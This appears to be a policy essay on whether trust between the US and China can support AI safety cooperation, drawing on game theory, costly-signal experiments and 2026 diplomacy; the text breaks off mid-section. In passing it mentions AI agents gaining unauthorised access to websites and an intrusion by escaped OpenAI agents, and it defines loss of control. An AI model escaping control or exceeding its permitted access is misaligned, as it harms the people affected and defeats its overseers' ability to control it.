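# Whether trust between the United States and China can support cooperation on AI safety

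## Background: the two governments, AI safety and the charge of containment

The United States and China build the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments say that people must stay in control of them. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, a line on which each government is to tell the other of serious AI incidents. Before they met, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had warned that safety talks might become another way of containing China, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Containment here means holding back China's technological rise. Washington suspects that Beijing would use talks to gain time, chips or influence.

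Trust here means the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of one's own restraint. Suppose Washington told American companies to slow down AI development. An American official who trusted Beijing in this sense would expect China to slow down too, while an official who lacked that trust would expect Chinese companies to use the extra months to catch up. Chinese officials need trust as well, because a country that accepts limits while it is behind has to believe that the leading country will not use those limits to keep it behind.

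Friendliness between leaders is different from trust. Trump and Xi embraced at the airport when Trump flew to Shenzhen for another summit in November 2026, and Trump spoke of his "very special relationship" with Xi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But two days before he landed, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

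### Four forms of cooperation

Cooperation on AI safety can mean exchanging views, warning each other of incidents, sharing testing methods, or accepting limits on AI development. Some of these require more trust than others because a government loses more if it has misjudged its partner.

Exchanging views is the easiest form of cooperation, because officials can describe what worries them without revealing what their best models can do. The two governments did this in September 2026, at the first session of what the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue ("the AI dialogue" from here on). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that this conversation about risk was the "low-hanging fruit".

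A warning of an incident reveals more, because the sender admits a failure and perhaps exposes a weakness. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, gave VOA the likely example of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Each government would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report such events, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an event must be before one notifies the other. The government receiving a warning would also have to decide whether to believe that the incident was an accident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University nonetheless argued, in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that a notification system does not require strategic mutual trust beforehand, because it rests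 on shared vulnerabilities. That seems right about setting up the system, but it is less certain that anyone will use it when the news is embarrassing, a doubt that Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, raised in the same article.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Some tests are more sensitive to share than others. A method for checking whether a model obeys an instruction to stop reveals little. A detailed test of how well a model breaks into computer networks also measures its value as a weapon, and a government may not want a rival to know which attacks it is watching for.

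Limits on AI require the most trust, because a side that keeps them makes an immediate sacrifice and may learn only later that the other side did not keep them. Bessent said the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement limits the use of AI. Limits could also apply to its development, for example through pacing, which means deliberately slowing work on the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said in Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative involving restrictions on a capability as "a trap". Verification, meaning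 technical or human checks that the other side keeps its promise, can partly replace trust.

The order is rough, since telling a rival about an accident in a military laboratory could take far more trust than sharing a safety test that anyone can already download.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

In English, "safety" usually means preventing harm in general, while "security" implies an adversary. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) draws this distinction and points out that Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Translators therefore have to choose between the two English words. When Chinese officials drafted a standard for generative AI services, they used "security" in their own English title, but the American translators wrote "safety" in most places, as a note in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence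 service* explains.

The standards do not resolve the ambiguity. One that CSET also translated lists more than 30 risks, including some that Western regulators would recognise, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information. It also gives guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and requires an assessment of the supply chain for the hardware the model runs on. *Anquan* therefore covers faulty software, censorship and dependence on foreign chips.

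The word *anquan* also carries political weight. China's doctrine of "comprehensive national security" covers politics, the economy and culture, and its primary goal is to protect the Communist Party's rule, according to Decoding China's *Security*. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six principal risks of AI, one of which was a threat to the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Americans offered cooperation on AI *anquan* may therefore wonder whether they are being asked to help with censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) judged key parts of the official Chinese idea of AI safety to be unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

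Chinese officials face this confusion too. American officials have justified blacklists and export controls on grounds of national security, and Chinese uses the same word for "security" and "safety". A Chinese official who reads "AI safety" in translation therefore has some reason to ask which is meant.

The two countries still have some common ground. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that a framework drafted under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator has included loss of control since September 2024. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the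 risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The two countries' vocabularies probably overlap most on accident prevention.

### Chips, distillation and open-weight models

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. The goods that matter here are advanced chips and the machines that make them. Developers train and run their models on very large numbers of these chips. Over the past decade, more computing power has reliably produced better models, as the research group Epoch AI argued in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company short of computing power also runs fewer experiments. The imbalance between American and Chinese developers is large. In 2025, the American laboratory Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

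Chips are also easier to stop at a border than ideas or software, which is why chip controls have become the main instrument of American policy and the main Chinese grievance. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can currently obtain under licence is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. Such a control both denies computing power to a foreign military and holds back the foreign industry, so it is impossible to tell from the control alone which effect its makers wanted more.

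Distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers, which can pass on the strong model's abilities at low cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Washington has accused several Chinese firms of doing it to rivals' models without permission. Beijing denies the accusation.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers that training produces, are public. Chinese developers have favoured releasing models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models only as a service. Openness helps defenders. For example, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less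 useful. But others can modify and redistribute an open-weight model with little oversight, and its developer cannot withdraw it. A promise to restrict open-weight releases would therefore cover only models not yet released.

### How far apart the two countries' models are

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and by most measures they are American. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capabilities index. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

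Estimates from 2026 fall within that range but disagree about whether the gap is growing. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model so far, was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that the agency probably had a political agenda, and pointed to an independent index on which the gap had held roughly steady. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing. Leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

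Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). A gap this small can be consistent with a lag of many months, meaning the time since the leading models performed as well as the trailing ones do now, because a small difference in score can correspond to many months of work.

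How Chinese models compare with American ones also depends on the task. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, topped a widely watched coding ranking in July 2026. That month, British and American government testers tried it on 41 known vulnerabilities in a web browser's software and measured how far it got towards a working attack. It averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

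Chinese AI seems to be four to eight months behind American AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump claiming a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which is more than his own government's testers found. The size of the gap matters for trust because, if the lead is eight months, an eight-month American pause that China did not match could erase it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has argued that China is close enough to believe it can catch up and that this complicates any talks. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions.

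### Who speaks for each government

China's Foreign Ministry states the general position. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" and asked for a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Commerce Ministry speaks about the talks because they are part of the two countries' trade consultations, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported. This arrangement involves people with real authority, but it also places AI safety alongside tariffs and chips, where either side may be tempted to trade one for another.

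Statements in state media such as *China Daily* and the Party-run *Global Times* carry less weight than a ministry's. Their editorials do not commit the government to anything, but they are good evidence of the suspicions that the Party is willing to air. State-linked experts are further removed from the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described how China's AI safety body, CnAISDA, gives prominence to people such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Officials listen to these experts, who can suggest ideas that a ministry could not but cannot make commitments on the government's behalf.

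In the United States, the White House has the final say and publishes the readout, a government's own summary of a meeting. The Treasury leads the AI dialogue, while the Commerce Department writes the export controls and houses CAISI, the testing centre. The departments do not always agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions before playing them down in November 2026. Officials in Beijing may therefore hear an offer from one department and a new restriction from another in the same week, without being able to tell whether the departments planned this or disagree.

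Laboratory executives speak for neither government, though Chinese commentators have often treated them as if they did. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a more moderate pace in September 2026, *China Daily* wrote of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Two weeks later, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

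### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much the United States and China can cooperate on AI safety, and each has limits. Theory and experiments show when rivals cooperate, but the players in them are not governments. Official statements are plentiful but may be tactical rather than sincere. The policy record, especially on chips, shows what a government did but not why. Security incidents can show whether the two sides fear the same things, though shared fears are not enough to make them act together. Past agreements show that rivals who distrust each other have accepted limits on their weapons, which were easier to count than copies of a computer file. Technical studies of verification can establish what inspectors could check, but not whether either government would let them in. The AI dialogue between the two governments is the most direct evidence, but it began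 only in September 2026.

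## Theory and experiments: how much trust cooperation needs

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself leave other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also seize German trade and colonies. Jervis thinks the British were right to see Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them, but that they often overlooked what their own ships could do to Germany. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary at the time, later argued that the arms race intensified because each side read the other's arms purchases as hostile, according to *Mistrust,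 Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a survey of research on how conflicts start.

American chip controls raise a similar difficulty because they slow all of Chinese AI, not just its military uses. If Beijing then spends heavily on its own chips to avoid depending on American goodwill, officials in Washington may take the spending as a sign of ambition.

The dilemma gets worse when officials do not realise they are in it. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, and that any country that felt threatened should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis used the exchange to illustrate a failure of empathy. A government sure of its own good intentions assumes others can see them too, so it treats an objection as evidence of guilt. An American official who thinks a safety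 rule is obviously harmless could make the same mistake if China complains about it.

But suspicion is sometimes correct. Jervis pointed out that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler's grievances as limited, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started. Kydd (2005), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, argued that Cold War suspicion of the Soviet Union was mostly well founded because Moscow was untrustworthy. Greedy and insecure states call for different policies. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, noted that the standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, while an insecure state presents a harder problem. Measures that would deter a greedy state make an insecure one more fearful.

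### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose each government must choose between slowing AI development and racing ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing no matter what the other does, because racing gains an advantage if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other races. If they choose only once, both race, even though both would prefer that both slow down. Trust cannot help here, because even a government that was certain the other would slow down would do better by racing.

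In the assurance game, each side would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. Political scientists also call this game the Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but he will stay only if he expects the others to stay. He may fear that one of them has misunderstood the plan or cannot resist a rabbit. If he says so, the others have a reason to doubt him and become more likely to leave.

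Which game a government is playing depends on what it wants. A leader who thinks a hurried race could end in loss of control for everyone, including the winner, has the preferences of the assurance game. One who thinks the first country to build far more capable AI will dominate the others for decades has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither government can directly observe which kind of leader it faces.

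Kydd built his theory of trust on this uncertainty. He treats trust as one side's estimate of the probability that the other has the preferences of the assurance game. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes his definition of a trustworthy side as one "willing to reciprocate cooperation".

The same essay reports a very different view from Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, who thought that what mattered was whether an agreement would leave both sides better off, and that trust was irrelevant. His view is plausible when the two sides will deal with each other many times, because each can punish a betrayal by refusing to cooperate afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that exploiting the other side is worth 5 points, mutual cooperation 4 and mutual refusal 2. A cheat gains 1 point today and loses 2 points in every later round,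 so cooperating is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This reasoning applies well to incident warnings, which governments could exchange year after year. It applies much less well to limits on AI development, which are hard to sustain without trust because one successful breach might produce a lead so large that later punishment no longer matters.

### The trust threshold

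A small calculation shows how the trust needed depends on what a government stands to lose. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Let mutual cooperation be worth 4, exploiting the other side 3, and mutual refusal 2. Being exploited is worth *s*, which is less than 2. If *p* is the probability that the other side cooperates, then cooperating is worth 4*p* + *s*(1 − *p*) on average and refusing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good as refusing when

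*p* ≥ (2 − *s*) / (3 − *s*).

The numerator, 2 − *s*, is what a government loses if it cooperates and the other side does not. The larger this loss, the more trust the government needs.

If keeping a limit on AI development while the other side cheats is the worst possible outcome for a government, then *s* = 0 and the threshold is 2/3. The government should accept the limit only if it thinks the other side is at least 67% likely to keep it. Sharing warnings of incidents and getting none in return does a government far less harm. With *s* = 1.8, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17%. Governments that distrust each other can therefore sensibly set up an incident channel while refusing to limit their models.

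The calculation assumes that a trustworthy government will cooperate, but it may not if it doubts the other side. If Washington is 80% sure that Beijing is trustworthy, and thinks a trustworthy Beijing would be 80% likely to trust Washington enough to act, then it should put the chance that Beijing cooperates at 64%, just below the limit. Two well-meaning governments could therefore fail to agree even if each has a fairly high opinion of the other.

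Jervis listed several things besides trust that make cooperation easier, and most of them correspond to a number in this calculation. One is how well a state could survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because, as an island, it had time to respond after an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb similarly argued that their country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters predicted that such a lead would be catastrophic. A long American lead in AI would likewise let Washington discover that Beijing was cheating and still recover.

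Shared danger also helps. If both governments come to think that an unrestrained race is worth 1 instead of 2, the trust needed for a limit falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But Jervis warned that when a state seems to have little choice but to cooperate, its partner can threaten to walk away unless it gets something extra. He described a game called Chicken, in which both sides dread a breakdown but each would still rather exploit the other, so each tries to convince the other that it will not back down. If an American president said that a slowdown was a matter of survival, Beijing might demand more in return for agreeing to one.

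### How the suspicion of containment changes the calculation

The discussion so far has treated the level of trust as fixed. In practice, a government revises its opinion of the other side each time the other side proposes something. Under Bayes' rule, the size of the revision depends on how likely a government with good intentions would have been to make the proposal, compared with a government with bad intentions.

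Suppose a Chinese official believes there is a 0.4 probability that Washington wants safety and a 0.6 probability that it wants containment. (These numbers are also illustrative.) Washington then proposes a rule that would preserve the American lead. The official thinks a government seeking safety would make this proposal with probability 0.5, since a leading country will often find such rules reasonable, and a government seeking containment would make it with probability 0.8. In 100 hypothetical cases, Washington wants safety in 40 and makes the proposal in 20 of those. It wants containment in the other 60 and makes the proposal in 48 of those. Washington therefore wants safety in only 20 of the 68 cases where it makes the proposal, so the official's trust falls from 0.4 to 0.29.

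Now suppose Washington binds itself, for example by accepting a limit that costs American companies more than Chinese ones. The official thinks that a government seeking safety would do this with probability 0.5 and one seeking containment with probability 0.1. Of the 100 imaginary Washingtons, 20 that want safety and six that want containment would act this way. Trust rises to 20/26, or 0.77.

The table compares these levels of trust with the threshold for each form of cooperation. It adds two more made-up values of *s*: 1.9 for exchanging views, where a side loses almost nothing if the other is insincere, and 1.5 for sharing testing methods.

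| Form of cooperation | Value of being exploited (*s*) | Trust needed | At the starting trust of 0.40 | After a proposal that preserves the lead (0.29) | After a self-binding act (0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging views | 1.9 | 0.09 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning of incidents | 1.8 | 0.17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing testing methods | 1.5 | 0.33 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accepting limits on development | 0 | 0.67 | No | No | Yes |

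One unwelcome proposal ends only the sharing of testing methods, which had a small margin to begin with. If each counted as fresh evidence, three such proposals in a row would lower trust to 0.14, too low even for incident warnings. That is probably too pessimistic, because the official would learn less from a second proposal by the same administration than from the first. If the self-binding act came after a single proposal that preserved the lead, trust would recover to 0.68, just enough for a limit.

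The official cannot observe whether Washington is sincere, so its sincerity does not enter into his calculation. Even an American government that wanted safety would reduce his trust by making the lead-preserving proposal, because a government bent on containment would have been more likely to make it. The effect of real proposals to slow AI down on his trust therefore depends on how close 0.5 and 0.8 are to the right probabilities. If both kinds of government were equally likely to make a proposal, it would not change his trust.

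### Costly signals

The self-binding act raised trust so much in the example because a government seeking containment would hardly ever have performed it. If the probability of such a government performing it had been 0.4, trust would have risen only to 0.45. A costly signal is an act that shows good intentions because a side with bad intentions would lose too much by performing it. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such signals can reassure the other side if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

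Trustworthy states should usually be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take a cooperative first step. Both kinds lose equally when someone exploits them, but only the untrustworthy kind also gives up a gain by not exploiting others. Kydd concluded that two trustworthy states can always find a first step of the right size, however little they trust each other at the start. The step has to be important enough that an untrustworthy state would rather take the immediate gain from cheating, and small enough that a trustworthy but nervous state will risk it, so it must be smaller when there is less trust.

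Offensive realists, international relations scholars who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that a step of the right size exists in practice. They argue that if a gesture is safe enough for a frightened state to make, a hostile state can fake it with little sacrifice. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in a laboratory at Purdue University. The 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, produced 8,046 observations over 18 sessions.

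In each game the computer paired two players at random and made each of them either "benign" or "hostile". In the second and final round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting the other, 33 cents if both refused and nothing if exploited. For a hostile player, the first two amounts were swapped. Players knew their own type but only the odds that the other was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by between 0.2 and 2. After seeing their partner's first-round choice, players guessed the partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right. By the same reasoning as in the worked example, cooperating in the second round is worthwhile for a benign player only if they think the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

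The signals worked in the direction Kydd expected. When the first round was worth little, hostile players often cooperated too, and benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, benign players made nearly 85% of them, but fewer benign players risked cooperating. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had a middling value.

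However, the effect was smaller than Kydd's theory predicted, and initial distrust mattered much more than he had expected. Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and under Kydd's model every pair of benign players should have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and stakes. Actual rates were far lower. When players started with a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even after a first round of middling value.

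This suggests that the size of the first step between the United States and China deserves more thought than it usually gets. Sharing a safety test that anyone can download is no evidence of good intentions, because a government with bad intentions would do it too. Halting a country's most advanced training run would be strong evidence, but neither government is likely to take the risk. Reporting an embarrassing incident promptly and honestly would be more convincing than sharing the test and less risky than halting the run.

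A public promise can also be a costly signal if a leader who breaks it suffers at home. Quek (2017), in *Type II Audience Costs*, studied this with an experiment on leaders who promise not to fight and then do. He found that they suffer for the inconsistency and also lose the credit they had earned for staying out. A promise to limit AI could reassure a rival in the same way, but only if the public would find out about a breach and could punish the leader for it. An American observer may doubt that these conditions hold in China.

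There is also evidence that senders overestimate the effect of their own signals. In three experiments that Quek published in 2016, players with more resolve were more willing to give up money to prove it, but the receivers did not back down as the senders had expected them to. Those signals were meant to show toughness, and signals of goodwill may work differently. Even so, a government would be unwise to assume that other governments will see its sacrifices as being as large as it does.

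### Relative gains

Even complete trust may not persuade the side that is behind to cooperate. Governments care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, as well as absolute gains. A mutual slowdown would preserve the current gap between American and Chinese models. A Chinese official could believe that Washington's offer was sincere and that American companies would keep their word, and still turn it down because China would remain second.

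In the worked example, suppose that a frozen gap lowers the value of a mutual slowdown to China by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. That is less than the 3 China would get by racing while the Americans slowed down. China now faces a prisoner's dilemma instead of an assurance game, and it would race however likely the Americans were to cooperate. Verification could still save the agreement, because 2.5 is better than the 2 that China gets from an unrestrained race, and inspectors could make cheating impractical. But if the frozen gap lowers the value of a mutual slowdown by 2.5, to 1.5, China prefers the race. Even perfect inspections would not help then, and the two sides would need different terms.

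A rule that froze both countries' AI capabilities at their current levels would preserve the American lead of several months, and Beijing might refuse it for that reason. A ceiling set at the level American models have already reached would let Chinese companies catch up, so Washington might refuse to give up its lead. Jervis cautioned that offering the other side benefits makes it more likely to cooperate, but helps only if those benefits don't also make it more dangerous later. Advanced chips, which Beijing would probably most like to receive in exchange for restraint, are the kind of benefit he warned about.

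Ordinary citizens care about relative gains too, at least in trade. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, ran parallel surveys in China and the United States and attributed trade tensions to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, ran a survey experiment during the US-China trade war. They found that when both countries stood to gain from a trade policy, people wanted their own country to gain more. When the other country stood to lose, some concern for the losers offset this preference. This leaves some room for agreements that hurt nobody, though the same may not hold for a technology with military uses.

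### Reactive devaluation

In the Bayesian example, the Chinese official marked down a proposal because of what it contained. People also mark down proposals because of who made them, which researchers call reactive devaluation. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described this tendency in 1991. Maoz, Ward and colleagues studied it with real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). They showed Israeli Jews a plan written by Israeli negotiators, telling some that it came from their own government and others that it came from the Palestinians. Participants liked the same text less when they thought it was Palestinian.

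In a second study by Maoz and colleagues, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. Hawkish Jews also judged a proposal to be bad for their own people when the researchers attributed it to Israel's dovish government. Distrust of one's own leaders can evidently have the same effect as distrust of an adversary. American and Chinese negotiators might therefore each have to defend an agreement to colleagues who suspect they gave too much away.

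Discounting a proposal because an adversary supports it is partly reasonable. As *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out, someone who is unsure what a proposal is worth can learn something from who supports it. Few politicians can evaluate a technical rule about AI for themselves, so an adversary's enthusiasm for one is a fair reason to look for hidden disadvantages. Discounting becomes a mistake when someone understands the terms and still rates the proposal lower, or assumes that everything good for the rival is bad for their own side. Preventing an accident that would harm both countries, for example, is good for both.

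A rule drafted jointly by Chinese and American scientists, or by a third country, might therefore get a fairer reading than the same rule from the White House. This would not address concerns about relative gains, however, because a mutual slowdown preserves the gap between the two countries no matter who proposes it.

### Survey experiments in China and the United States

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics to see how prone each was to the thinking behind the security dilemma. People who think this way regard their own side's actions as defensive and fail to realise how the other side sees those actions. The researchers found evidence of this thinking in both countries, and it was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

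They also tested the most popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed which policies respondents preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. It could backfire when respondents felt that the other country threatened their own country's identity or goals. Someone who imagines the reasoning of a rival they already fear may well conclude that the rival is planning something hostile.

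In *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tried other remedies in parallel surveys in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to calm such fears: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the countries' economic ties, the existence of nuclear weapons, and the fact that the security dilemma works in both directions. None appeared to reduce the sense of threat easily.

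These results are evidence against the idea that people will trust each other once someone explains the problem to them. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, came to a similar conclusion about professionals. She considers perspective-taking necessary but error-prone, since American observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto the Chinese and Chinese observers tend to see an adversary. Negotiators do have one advantage over survey respondents, however, because they can ask what the other side thinks instead of guessing, and then check the answer against what the other government does.

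The newest surveys cover rules for AI in general but do not test an agreement between the United States and China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents also chose between packages of rules with varying features. On average across the seven countries, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in the workplace and in policing and stronger for military AI, where governments are probably the least willing to accept such rules.

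Support for international rules looks encouraging, but respondents did not have to say whether they would trust Beijing or Washington to follow them. Fear of AI also does not always make people favour restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The researchers expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of these uses, but found that they were more supportive. Perhaps people who think a technology is dangerous do not want their rivals to be the only ones who have it. If leaders reason the same way, warnings about the dangers of AI could speed up the race instead of slowing it.

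### From students and survey respondents to governments

The students at Purdue were playing for about a dollar a game. They knew the exact payoffs and the exact odds that their partner was benign, which no government will ever know. Yoder and Haynes made the test easy in this way because a theory that performs poorly under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better in a crisis. But the students could not talk to their partners, consult experts or inspect anything. The finding that low initial trust makes cooperation harder probably applies to governments, but the failure rate of 60% to 80% is not a forecast for US-China talks.

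Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, analysed 162 pairs of experimental results in which researchers had tried the same treatment on political elites and on the general public. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, gave a survey experiment to members of the Israeli parliament and found that costly signals affected their judgement of an adversary's resolve, as they affected the public's. How credible the politicians found a signal varied more with their views on foreign policy than with their military or political experience. A Chinese concession might therefore persuade one American administration but not the next. It is less clear how far these findings apply to senior leaders in Beijing, who do not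 take part in foreign academics' surveys.

Leaders also decide with advisers, who may not correct their errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large group experiments on reactive devaluation and similar tendencies. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals, whether or not one member was in charge. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups initially estimated an adversary's resolve to be higher than individuals did, and then changed their minds less after receiving new information. If committees treat signals of goodwill the same way, each government will need to send more of them than the calculation with Bayes' rule implies.

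Surveys most directly measure public opinion, which matters to governments mainly because it limits what they can do. American leaders may think that limit is tighter than it is. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of surveys of American foreign policy elites and the American public from 2004 to 2024, and found that the elites believed the public was more isolationist than it was.

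In China, how a leader makes a concession seems to matter a great deal. For *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston ran a survey experiment there in 2015 on how leaders could justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose when the leader cited China's peaceful identity, the cost of conflict to its development, or mediation by the United Nations. It fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists, when the leader backed down under American military threats. A limit on AI is a different kind of concession, but a Chinese leader would probably find it easier to accept one at the United Nations than under pressure from an American chip ban.

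## What Chinese officials and state media say about safety rules

The previous section described a hypothetical Chinese official who discounted an American proposal because it would preserve the American lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a real proposal of that kind on 12 September 2026, in an essay that called for both slower frontier development and tighter chip controls on China. Chinese officials, newspapers and experts replied within two days. Much of what they wrote drew on an argument that Chinese authors had made between May and July.

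### The containment argument

The argument starts with American export controls. On 13 May, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that Washington increasingly presents export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances as matters of national security (Xiao, 2026). Others say more bluntly that American politicians use security as a pretext for holding China back.

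Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain China, fearing that safety could serve as a pretext just as national security can. Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg reported the warning in a September column carried by the Korea Times, and she was the one who connected it to American blacklists and export controls. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai had made a similar point on 14 May, writing that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security matters. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by the research group Concordia AI, summarises several essays, including hers.

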